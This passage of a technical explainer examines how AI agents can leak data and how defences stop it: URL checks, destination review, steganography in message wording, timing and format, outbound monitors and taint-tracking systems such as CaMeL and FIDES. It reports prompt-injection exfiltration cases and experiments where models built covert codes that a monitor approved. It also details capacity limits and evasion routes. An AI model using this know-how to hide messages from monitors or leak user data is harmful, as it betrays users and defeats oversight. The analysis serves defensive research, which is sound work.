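The reasoning is that an address already published on the web is unlikely to contain private data from a user's conversation. A news article's address passes the check, but fails if the user's email is added to the end. The EchoLeak image would probably have failed too, because its full address contained the stolen data. OpenAI applies the check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

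OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many attacks the check stopped in tests or how often it interrupted harmless browsing. Interruptions are probably common for agents that work with private pages or signed links, since a public crawler can't have found those addresses.

The check also doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through its choice of which public addresses to open. Embrace The Red notes that an attacker with many indexed pages can learn something from which ones the agent opens, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. By the rule that Borders and Prakash use for links, leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 50 visits if the attacker had 36 pages, and at least 22 with 4,096.

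Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. With 36 pages, the visits could then convey only about 140 bits, just over half the key. With 4,096 pages, the rule would hardly matter, because the agent could send the whole key in 22 visits without repeating a page. But 22 visits to one little-known site might well stand out in a log of domains, so the rule works better combined with a check of that log.

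Anthropic had trouble with a similar rule. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer from which pages Claude opened. By July 2026, Anthropic had closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow such links. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports the same weakness in an earlier OpenAI rule, under which ChatGPT opened links only exactly as given.

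The public-index check protects only the products that use it, and Embrace The Red warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about it. ChatGPT also appears to treat any address the user types as safe for the rest of the session.

For people at high risk, OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits browsing to stored copies of pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a site's owner can't learn which page the agent chose. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a prompt injection in a stored page can still distort the agent's answer. Willison infers from this setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

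### When a bad destination becomes normal

A simple first-contact detector raises one alert for each new destination and then treats that destination as known. If nobody reviews the alert, every later request to the attacker's server looks normal. The same happens if the leak starts while the detector is still learning. The automatic lists used for DNS carry this risk too. An attacker could also have the agent make a harmless visit first and ask for the data a week later.

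An operator can prevent some of this by adding a destination to the known list only after someone has reviewed it. Approvals should also expire, because a domain can change hands. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce's agent product still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed. They registered it and showed that they could make the agent send them sales contacts. A check of registration dates would probably have revealed the change of owner.

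A change to the agent can also make old approvals unsafe. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, fixed in November 2026. After a third-party add-on changed, the software could send a developer's access keys to unauthorised destinations without asking for approval again.

### The cost of reviewing new destinations

At one minute per domain, the browsing agent's 2,000 new domains a day would take 33 hours to review. Using the organisation's history cuts this to 100 domains, or an hour and 40 minutes, which is still a lot for one agent. The agent with a fixed job needs one minute of review a day. An operator could even block all new destinations for that agent and handle exceptions by hand.

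Asking the user to approve each destination shifts the checking to the user without making it more reliable. OpenAI warns that people who see frequent alerts learn to click through them. Anthropic measured a similar effect in a study of 1,053 paid testers, which Willison summarises. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands.

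Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer, and paid testers may care less about the outcome than people using their own files. The study tested commands rather than destinations, but an unfamiliar domain name usually looks less alarming than a dangerous command, so users would probably approve bad destinations even more often. Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks, and has put most of its engineering effort into restricting what its agents can access.

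## Can data hidden in ordinary messages be found?

Data hidden in an ordinary message can be hard or impossible to find, but a monitor can often destroy it without finding it. The drawbacks of doing this depend on where the data is.

| Where the data is | What a monitor can do | Cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters and formatting | Rewrite the message in one standard form | Almost none for plain English text | Nothing through the variations that the rules cover |
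| Word choice and phrasing | Replace the wording | Some changes of meaning, and time | The choice of what to say |
| Timing, size and order of messages | Use a fixed schedule, standard lengths and a standard order | Delay and filler | Whether the agent sends anything at all |

### Invisible characters and formatting

Computers store text as numbered characters under a standard called Unicode, and some of these characters display nothing. An agent can hide data in a status note by adding them, without changing how the note looks. It can also swap a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet, or rearrange the fields in a data record. Ten fields have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the order alone can carry 21 bits of hidden data.

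Canonicalisation, the remedy, rewrites every message into one standard form so that meaningless variations can't carry data. The monitor deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and sorts the fields. Because it does this to every message, it doesn't need to work out which ones contain hidden data.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, removed invisible characters from 104 model-written responses, and none of the hidden messages survived. They caution that operators would have to test such rules on legitimate formatting and on other languages. Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character inside some words. A rule that turned Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters would garble an email in Russian. Extra spaces are harder to remove safely, because they line up tables and affect how some program code runs.

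### A limit on every detector

Word choice has no standard form that a monitor can restore without loss. Whether a monitor can at least detect data hidden there depends on how much the hiding changes the text. Christian Cachin, who studied the problem in the 1990s, treated detection as a statistical test, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains. (Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another.) The detector has to decide whether a message came from the normal distribution $P$ or from the distribution $Q$ that hiding produces. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two:

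$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. $D$ is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For any detector, however clever,

$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \sqrt{D/2}$$

A perfect detector has a total of 0. A detector that flags 1% of messages at random has a total of 1, because it flags 1% of the unaltered messages and misses 99% of the altered ones. For $n$ independent messages, $nD$ replaces $D$.

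Suppose an agent writes a daily status note, and normally uses "completed" in 70% of its notes and "finished" in the other 30%. It then starts using the choice to send the bits of a random key, so each word appears half the time. This gives

$$D = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

| Notes examined | Lowest total error the formula allows | Total error of the best detector |
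|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

From 25 notes on, the formula gives a negative number, so it no longer limits the detector, but detection is still unreliable. After 24 notes, the best detector has a false-alarm rate of about 15% and misses about 15% of leaks. Reducing both to 1% takes about 125 notes, by which time the agent has sent nearly half of a 256-bit key.

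This example also favours the detector, which is given the two words to check and exactly how often the agent normally uses each. A monitor checking thousands of word pairs would need stronger evidence for each pair to avoid constant false alarms.

### The square-root law

The agent can make detection harder by hiding data in only some of its notes. If it uses a share $f$ of them, chosen by a secret list it shares with the receiver, the word frequencies shift by only $0.2f$. For small shifts, $D$ is proportional to the square of the shift, here about $0.095f^2$. To keep $nD$ constant as the number of notes $n$ grows, the agent must reduce $f$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of hidden bits, $nf$, therefore grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

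For instance, the agent could hide about 5 bits in 100 notes, or 46 bits in 10,000, while keeping every detector's total error at 0.9 or above. Under the same limit, hiding a 256-bit key would take about 310,000 notes.

*Information Forensics and Security* (2023) gives a general result for images, the square-root law, under which anyone who hides data imperfectly in $n$ images must keep the total hidden data in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ or face almost certain detection. This is a good reason to keep long records, because a monitor that checks each day separately lets the hidden total grow in proportion to time, while one that pools its evidence limits the sender to ten times as much hidden data in a hundred times as many messages.

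However, the law assumes that the detector knows what normal messages look like and that hiding data disturbs them, which may not be true for AI agents. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the cover material, instead of only altering it, can hide an amount proportional to $n$. This may apply to agents, since they write their own messages. Even for images, *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds that the law isn't usable as it stands, because a picture with a lot of texture hides data better than a plain one.

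In the example, the agent could choose its words so that "completed" still appeared in 70% of notes. $D$ would then be zero, and no detector could do better than chance. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the hidden data per message can approach the entropy of the normal messages, which is 0.88 bits per note here. The agent would therefore lose only 12% of its capacity by hiding the data perfectly.

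### What provably undetectable text requires

Language models make this kind of hiding practical. A provably secure scheme encrypts the secret data with a shared key and uses the result in place of the random numbers that normally pick each token. Each token still appears with its usual probability, so an observer without the key can't tell the result from the model's ordinary output.

The guarantee has strict conditions:

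- The sender needs the model's exact probabilities. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), earlier provably secure methods all depend on them, though the paper proposes one that doesn't.
- The receiver needs the key, the same context and usually the exact same language model, as *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) specifies.
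- The receiver has to recover every token, as *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) points out. This can fail because the same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way.
- The text has to arrive nearly unchanged. *STEAD* (2026) describes a method that tolerates limited substitutions, insertions and deletions, but most methods have no such protection.
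- The sender's model has to be an exact model of normal text.

The last condition is the hardest for an attacker to meet. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that anyone can exactly quantify how plausible a text is. If an agent normally writes with a large commercial model but hides data using a small open one, the altered notes will match the small model's style instead of the agent's usual one. A monitor with a long record of the agent's notes might detect the change.

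*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways to hide data in text and 60 ways to detect it. Of six provably secure methods it compares, four leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The survey found that no existing method combined unchanged probabilities, error-free recovery and low computing needs.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) presents one such method. Detectors trained to recognise its output were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Three human judges, who saw 250 altered texts and 250 normal ones, also struggled to tell them apart. These results fit the theory, but the normal texts were presumably ordinary outputs of the same models, so the results don't show that the altered texts would pass as a particular agent's emails.

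### Models that learn to hide data by themselves

Prompt injection can give an agent a code to use, but recent models can also develop one without help. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a 60-round game. In each round, one model learned which of four network connections was malicious, then summarized a public incident report that didn't contain the answer. Its instructions were to keep the answer confidential. The other model read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was correct, and the pair scored only if it was.

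GPT-5.6 Sol was the receiver in every game and also the monitor. The monitor saw only the report and the proposed summary, and was told to block anything that seemed to disclose the secret, including in code. Each sender played ten games. In the table, a blocked message counts as a wrong answer, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Sender | Correct answers after 60 rounds | Correct answers without the receiver's memory | Messages the monitor approved |
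|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

Memory mattered because the receiver had learned over the earlier rounds what small differences in wording meant. The monitor had no such memory. It also approved some updates that were not subtle. Dineen and colleagues judged 228 of the final Sol and Terra updates free of unsupported claims and of one obvious kind of code. By my count of the tests, there were 320 final updates in total, so the monitor let through about 90 that a stricter review would have questioned.

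The two Claude models and Luna scored low for different reasons. The monitor blocked nearly all of Sonnet's final messages. Most of Luna's got through, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Opus established a channel in three of its ten games.

The game rewarded the models for leaking, and the receiver got feedback after every round. An outside attacker who only reads an agent's messages can't give such feedback, but could put a code in an injected instruction. With four possible answers, each message carries at most 2 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 128 messages.

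Earlier results were weaker. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to describe images in a way that an overseer wouldn't understand. On one set of images, receivers that hadn't been taught the code outperformed the overseer by 12 percentage points with GPT, 4 with Pixtral and 2 with Qwen. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Sol.

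### Comparing readers instead of texts

Detectors that look for unusual text need to know what normal text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, avoid this by comparing how much a message helps two readers. One is the suspected receiver, and the other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If $U$ is a reader's score on a task, the steganographic gap is

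$$\Delta = (U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}})_{\text{receiver}} - (U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}})_{\text{trusted}}$$

In the Sol games, the receiver scored 98.8% with the real message and 27.5% when a standard reply replaced it, a gain of about 71 points. Without its memory, the receiver scored 26.2% with the real message, about 1 point above chance. The gap between these two gains is therefore roughly 70 points, although the monitor had approved every message.

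This test can reveal even a code that leaves the text statistically indistinguishable from ordinary messages, but it requires observing the receiver's decisions. The operator can do that when both agents belong to the same organisation, but not when the receiver is an attacker reading emails elsewhere.

### Rewriting only the suspicious messages

A monitor can rephrase messages to destroy a code hidden in their wording. To reduce overhead, an operator might rephrase only the messages that a detector flags, but any message the detector misses goes out unchanged. Dimgba and Williams measured how much protection is lost by rephrasing selectively.

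They generated responses with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and used software to hide data in each in three ways: through the choice of tokens, the choice of synonyms and invisible characters. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, did the rewriting. For each method, the table shows how many of the 104 hidden messages the receiver could no longer recover in full. The cautious detector's target false-alarm rate was 1%.

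| | Every response treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym choice | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Harmless responses changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriting worked almost every time, but the cautious detector sent only one of the 104 responses with hidden synonyms to be rewritten. Across all three kinds, the detector ranked an altered response above a harmless one about 90% of the time, but for synonyms alone it did so only 73% of the time. The synonym messages were just one to four bits each, so they changed the text very little.

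An attacker can exploit such a difference by switching methods. In a smaller trial with 48 responses, an attacker that kept using the same method recovered 10 bits in the last round, while one that switched after each failure recovered 19 or 20. The gain came from only six or seven responses and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Making the rewriting random didn't clearly help.

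The study used small models and fixed codes, so the exact rates won't carry over to current agents. The main result should still hold, because a rewriter can't disrupt a message it never receives. A detector sensitive enough to catch most synonym codes also alters a third of the harmless responses, so an operator may do better to rewrite everything sent to a risky recipient.

### Metere's ten stages and capacity budget

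Metere proposes a monitor that combines these remedies. All outbound text passes through one checkpoint, and the design has ten stages:

- Three stages inspect the message. They look for credentials and labelled private data, estimate how much hidden data the text could carry, and flag near-copies of earlier messages.
- Four stages rewrite it. They standardise characters and field order, reduce repeated spaces and punctuation, replace synonyms and grammatical variants with one fixed choice, and have a language model rephrase the whole text.
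- Three stages control the traffic. They add random delays, limit rates and release times, and send filler messages.

An operator would run at most one of the two stages that change the wording, the fixed rules or the language model.

The capacity budget gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits that refills at a steady rate. In an invented example, the allowance is 256 bits and refills at 8 bits an hour. A message contains a 40-character block in base64, a common way to write binary data as text. Each character can carry 6 bits, so the monitor subtracts 240 bits from the allowance, leaving 16. An hour later, only 24 bits would be available, so the monitor would delay or cancel a message containing a second such block.

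This works for blocks that look random but is probably much less effective for ordinary prose, because the estimate relies on entropy, encoded blocks and how well the text compresses. Counting everything that prose could carry against the budget would use it up at once. Even at one bit per character, a rough figure for very good compression of English, a 500-character note could carry almost two 256-bit keys.

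Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide data in text, images or sound, each paired with a program that tries to read it back. The measure is the mutual information between a hidden bit $X$ and the recovered bit $Y$, which is the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy that remains once the receiver knows $Y$:

$$I = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

For random bits, this measure is 1 if the receiver always reads the bit correctly, about 0.53 if the receiver is right 90% of the time, and 0 if the receiver does no better than chance. A statistical correction removes the small positive values that limited samples produce even when no information gets through.

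| Data hidden in text by | Reduction with default settings | Reduction with every stage active |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, text-direction controls, look-alike letters and field order (five tests) | 100% | 100% |
| Spaces, punctuation, synonyms and base64 blocks (four tests) | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages (one test) | Not measured | 100% |

By default, most stages only record what they would have done, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. They flagged all the hidden messages in the second row but let them through. The paper reports an average reduction of 60.2% across eleven channels with the default settings, but its table has only ten channels, and the nine measured rows average about 56%.

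### What "zero capacity" covers

The claim of zero capacity applies only to the encoders tested. The fixed wording rules remove data hidden in the choice between synonyms they list, but a code based on other words would pass through. The language-model stage might stop such a code, but Metere left that stage out of the benchmark because its output varies. That stage also lets the message through unchanged if the model is unavailable.

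The image results have a similar limit. The monitor rounds each colour value slightly, which destroyed the two faintest kinds of hidden data tested, but Metere concedes that somewhat larger changes to the image would survive. An image's average brightness can still carry up to 3 bits by default, because removing it completely would make every image equally bright.

For sound, the monitor removes very faint tones and frequencies that people can't hear. It can't reliably tell audible data from music, so the design scrambles all images and recordings except those that approved software has signed. A compromised program that still has access to its signing key could get its output exempted until it restarts.

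The text checkpoint doesn't inspect interactive message elements or information outside the message body, and the operator has to build a separate checkpoint for images and sound. The monitor also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the machine it runs on. Metere, the paper's only author, works for the company that makes the product, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate on harmless messages. The paper's proposal to measure leaks in bits is more useful than its 100% score, because others can add new encoders and repeat the test.

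### Timing, size and order

An agent can hide data in the pauses between its messages, just as malware can hide it in the timing of DNS lookups. In Metere's tests, rounding the send times to a fixed grid reduced the leak to about a fifth of its original size. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured leak to zero.

That test used an attacker who sends quickly enough to keep messages waiting. The monitor enforces a minimum gap between messages, but a slower sender can leave longer gaps and encode data in their length. An agent that can choose whether to send a message each minute can signal up to 1,440 bits a day, enough for more than five 256-bit keys. With one slot an hour, the limit is 24 bits a day, so a key takes about 11 days.

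To close this channel, the monitor has to send filler whenever the agent has nothing to send. Two programs that exchange data all day can ignore filler, but customers won't accept an empty email every hour. Filler is off by default in Metere's design. In practice, then, reducing the leak for most agents means delaying their messages longer.

Message length can carry data too. An operator can limit this by padding messages to standard lengths. With four standard lengths, each message's length can convey at most 2 bits. Metere lists length as a possible carrier, but the published results don't include a test of it. The order of files in a batch can also carry data, but this is easier to prevent. Four files have 24 possible orders, which can encode about 4.6 bits, and sorting the files by a fingerprint of their contents removes that capacity. The pages of a report have to stay in sequence, so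 the monitor needs an exception for them.

### Paraphrases and templates

Rewriting every message makes up for weak detectors, but it can change facts. When another Sol agent paraphrased the final messages in the Sol games, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. However, Dineen and colleagues judged that in only 28 of the 160 rewrites, the report supported the original message and the rewrite kept its facts. One rewrite changed available logs to logs under active review. Dimgba and Williams found that their rewritten harmless responses were about 96% similar to the originals, but a program calculated that score, and one wrong word in a contract could matter a great deal.

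Paraphrasing also worked less well against agents that had time to adapt. In three new games, the paraphraser rewrote every message from the first round onward. The receivers still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% by round 60, compared with 100% in matching games without paraphrasing. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) cites earlier research in which hidden coordination also survived paraphrasing. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so an agent can still send data through its choice of which true facts to mention or emphasise.

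A fixed template gives a firmer limit. If an agent can only mark a task as waiting, started, blocked or finished, each update carries at most 2 bits, whatever code it uses. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 128 days at one update a day, but just over two hours at one a minute, so templates also need a rate limit. They also need one wording for each meaning, because a choice between equivalent wordings can carry data. In another of Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the sender could choose only among four ready-made summaries of the same facts, and pairs of Sol agents still communicated the secret with 95% accuracy.

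Ordinary software can sometimes fill in the template without the agent. If the task system records when work is finished, the agent can't hide data in its choice of status. This is Lampson's masking applied to one field, and it adds almost no delay. This approach suits status updates, invoices and requests between programs. For a letter to a customer, a template would remove much of what makes the agent useful, so the operator has to accept that the letter could carry some hidden data or have a person rewrite it.

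## Does tracking where content came from catch what volume misses?

Tracking where content came from can stop a leak of any size because it checks the content's source, not its length or appearance. Agent systems built on this idea blocked nearly all the attacks in published tests, though several also failed many harmless tasks. Most tests used attacks that an agent could complete in one go, so they give little direct evidence about slow leaks.

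A request carrying four characters of an access key barely changes the byte count, and those characters have no more entropy than the word "page". But a monitor can block the request solely because it has a record that the characters came from a file of access keys. This kind of record is called content provenance. Software usually builds it through taint tracking, which labels data when the agent reads it and copies the label to everything derived from it. Information-flow control adds rules about where data with each label may go.

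### From a personnel record to an email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out such rules for FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a colleague's personnel record and a project plan, then email the summary to Ben. The plan includes comments from an outside supplier.

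| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Personnel record | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Yes |
| Project plan | Ana, Ben, Dev | No |
| Summary of both | Ana, Ben | No |
| Four characters from the summary | Ana, Ben | No |

Only people who may read both sources may read the summary, so the software keeps only the names on both sources' reader lists. The summary is untrusted because one of its sources is. Four characters copied from it would inherit the same label, as would a translation or an encrypted version.

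Before the agent sends the email, the software can apply two rules. A secrecy rule requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. It allows Ben but rejects an attacker's address and Dev, who isn't allowed to read the personnel record. A trust rule requires the decision to send the email to depend only on trusted data, so it blocks an email that the agent sends because of an instruction in a supplier's comment. Ana's email passes only if the model that decides to send it hasn't read the supplier comments, so FIDES hides them from that model.

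Some systems, such as the one in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), let a tool send data out if either of the two rules is satisfied, so a trusted request from the user can override the secrecy rule. That makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't help with an agent that improvises. The agent in Anthropic's example that relayed a message through a calendar invite may have read nothing untrusted, in which case only the secrecy rule could have stopped it.

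The labels also depend on good records at the source. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and an operator could take similar lists from document permissions. But if someone pastes a password into a public page, the password will be labeled public wherever the agent sends it.

### Matching, decoys and labels

Two older methods also look for the content itself. In document matching, a monitor keeps fingerprints of confidential files and searches outbound text for overlaps. With decoys, the operator plants false records, such as a made-up customer or a key that opens nothing. An alert goes off if a decoy appears in an outbound message or somebody tries to use it.

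| Method | After rewording | After translation | After splitting into short pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document matching | Exact matching fails, matching by meaning may work | Works only if the matcher handles both languages | Usually fails |
| Decoys | Work if the false name or key survives | Same | Searching messages usually fails, but an alert on use still works |
| Taint tracking | Works | Works | Works |

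Splitting a document into short pieces defeats document matching because the same pieces appear in ordinary text. A matcher that looks for runs of four characters, for example, would find "tion" in almost every English message. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) note in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that pattern-based detectors miss reworded data, and that measures of similarity in meaning fail on short or restructured text.

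Decoys work best against bulk theft. If 100 of a company's 10,000 customer records are false, a thief who takes 40 records a day at random has a 33% chance of taking a decoy on the first day and a 94% chance within a week. A thief who wants one particular customer's record probably won't take a decoy. An alert triggered when someone uses a decoy comes after the data has left.

Taint tracking still works after all three changes only if the software monitors every step. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves a confidential sales forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. If the memory stores the text without its label, the report looks harmless. The same would happen if an agent wrote a secret to a file and a script that doesn't support labels read it back.

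### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program that determines which tools to call.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside material such as emails and extracts the values that the program needs.
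3. The software running the program stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies it.

An injected instruction can corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

FIDES lets the planning model revise its plan as it learns more. When a tool returns data that would restrict what the agent may do next, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model about it, or open it. Once the planner opens it, everything the planner writes afterwards carries the variable's label. The planner can also limit the isolated model to answering yes or no, and a policy may allow such an answer because it reveals at most one bit.

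Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that data can lose its label when one agent passes work to another. In their demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an injected instruction. One agent fetched the data, and a second summarized it in a request to a third, which sent messages. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the third treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, keeps the labels attached and sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner never reads the data.

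Shim and colleagues built FLOWSEAL to defend against a different attacker, who simply asks the agent for things. In one of their attacks, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and false statements about a person's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The remaining statements reveal the truth without the agent sending any confidential text, so neither a byte count nor a document matcher would reveal the leak.

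FLOWSEAL labels each sensitive record with its owner and uses software outside the agent's model to intercept every outbound action. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and classifies the output as "safe" or "blocked".

The table gives the main results. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and MultiAgentDojo divides the same tasks among several agents.

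| System | Security test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL | Same | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 50%, down from 84% |
| FLOWSEAL | Requests disguised as shared work | 52.2% of sensitive items | 0.5% of sensitive items | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best other defence |

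The task figures for CaMeL and multi-CaMeL come from AssetOpsBench, a separate test about industrial equipment. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the task score by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more. The FIDES percentages are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments. An agent with the same policies but no hidden variables completed 42% of tasks. With the more capable o1 model, FIDES's lead over such an agent grew from 8 points to 16.

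Secondary accounts disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* concludes that tracking with variables also slows agents substantially, which limits its use where quick responses matter.

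These security results are weaker evidence about protecting confidential data than they seem, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL and multi-CaMeL without any secrecy policies. The improvement came entirely from keeping injected text out of the plans, and it was mostly seen in older models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might do better.

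The test of FIDES favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could come through a field the labels had missed. They tested only one style of attack. They also hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was merely confidential.

FLOWSEAL's test concerns confidential data, and across all the researchers' tests at most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. But FLOWSEAL relies on a separate model to judge whether an output derives from a protected record. This brings back part of the problem that labels were meant to solve, because a four-character fragment contains little evidence of its source. FLOWSEAL's security proof excludes cases where this model wrongly answers "safe". Blocking on the label alone would catch the fragment, but it would also stop many of the agent's harmless messages.

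### Labels that spread to everything

The most common objection to taint tracking is what researchers call label creep, in which labels accumulate until the agent can do almost nothing. Suppose 3% of the documents an agent reads are confidential. The chance that it has read at least one is 50% after 23 documents and 95% after 100. Once it has read one, everything it writes afterwards carries a confidential label.

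Label creep is worse with language models than with ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which inputs produced an output, but a model's output may depend on anything in its prompt. If an agent read a contract an hour before writing an email, nobody can be sure that the contract didn't influence the email's wording. The cautious rule is therefore to give every output the combined label of the whole prompt.

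One remedy is to hide data in variables, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Another is to divide the work so that fewer agents see confidential data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this division without language models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a confidential label or ran under one.

Sending all messages through a central agent, rather than letting agents contact each other directly, raised that share by about 5 percentage points in groups of five agents handling tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them confidential. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the confidential tools to only a few of them. But adding agents also adds links to monitor, from 10 in a fully connected group of five to 190 in a group of 20. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent label creep, so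 the researchers concluded that operators also need a safe way to remove labels.

Software can also try to work out which messages influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research that does this and then generates the reply again from only those messages. The new reply doesn't need the labels of the messages left out, because the model didn't see those messages when writing it.

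*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels while missing real flows in 3.9% of episodes. That trade-off would suit many operators, but the labels can no longer guarantee that every real flow is tracked. An attacker who learned which kinds of text tend to lose their labels could use that text repeatedly, so the average miss rate may understate the risk.

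### Who approves the exceptions

Someone has to decide when a rule shouldn't apply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Declassification, which matters more for leaks, permits the release of restricted data.

Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES to reduce the number of decisions the user has to make. Their system, Prudentia, tells the agent about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten tasks needs one request instead of ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval.

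Most of this saving concerns trust. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, and they preferred to ask the user about each action. FLOWSEAL can ask the data's owner for permission to share specific records with a specific recipient. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays until the action meets a written release rule, and a model's explanation cannot remove it.

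Human approval is a weak defence against a hidden leak. Most of Anthropic's testers simply clicked through, but even an approver who reads a summary carefully can't see a code in its choice of synonyms. Releasing the summary also releases the hidden data, unless the operator standardises the wording too.

### Leaks through a choice of action

Suppose an agent's program opens one public page if a patient's record contains a certain diagnosis, and another page if it doesn't. Neither address contains anything from the record, so a tracker that labels only the data in a request would let both through. But anyone who can see which page the program opened learns whether the patient has the diagnosis.

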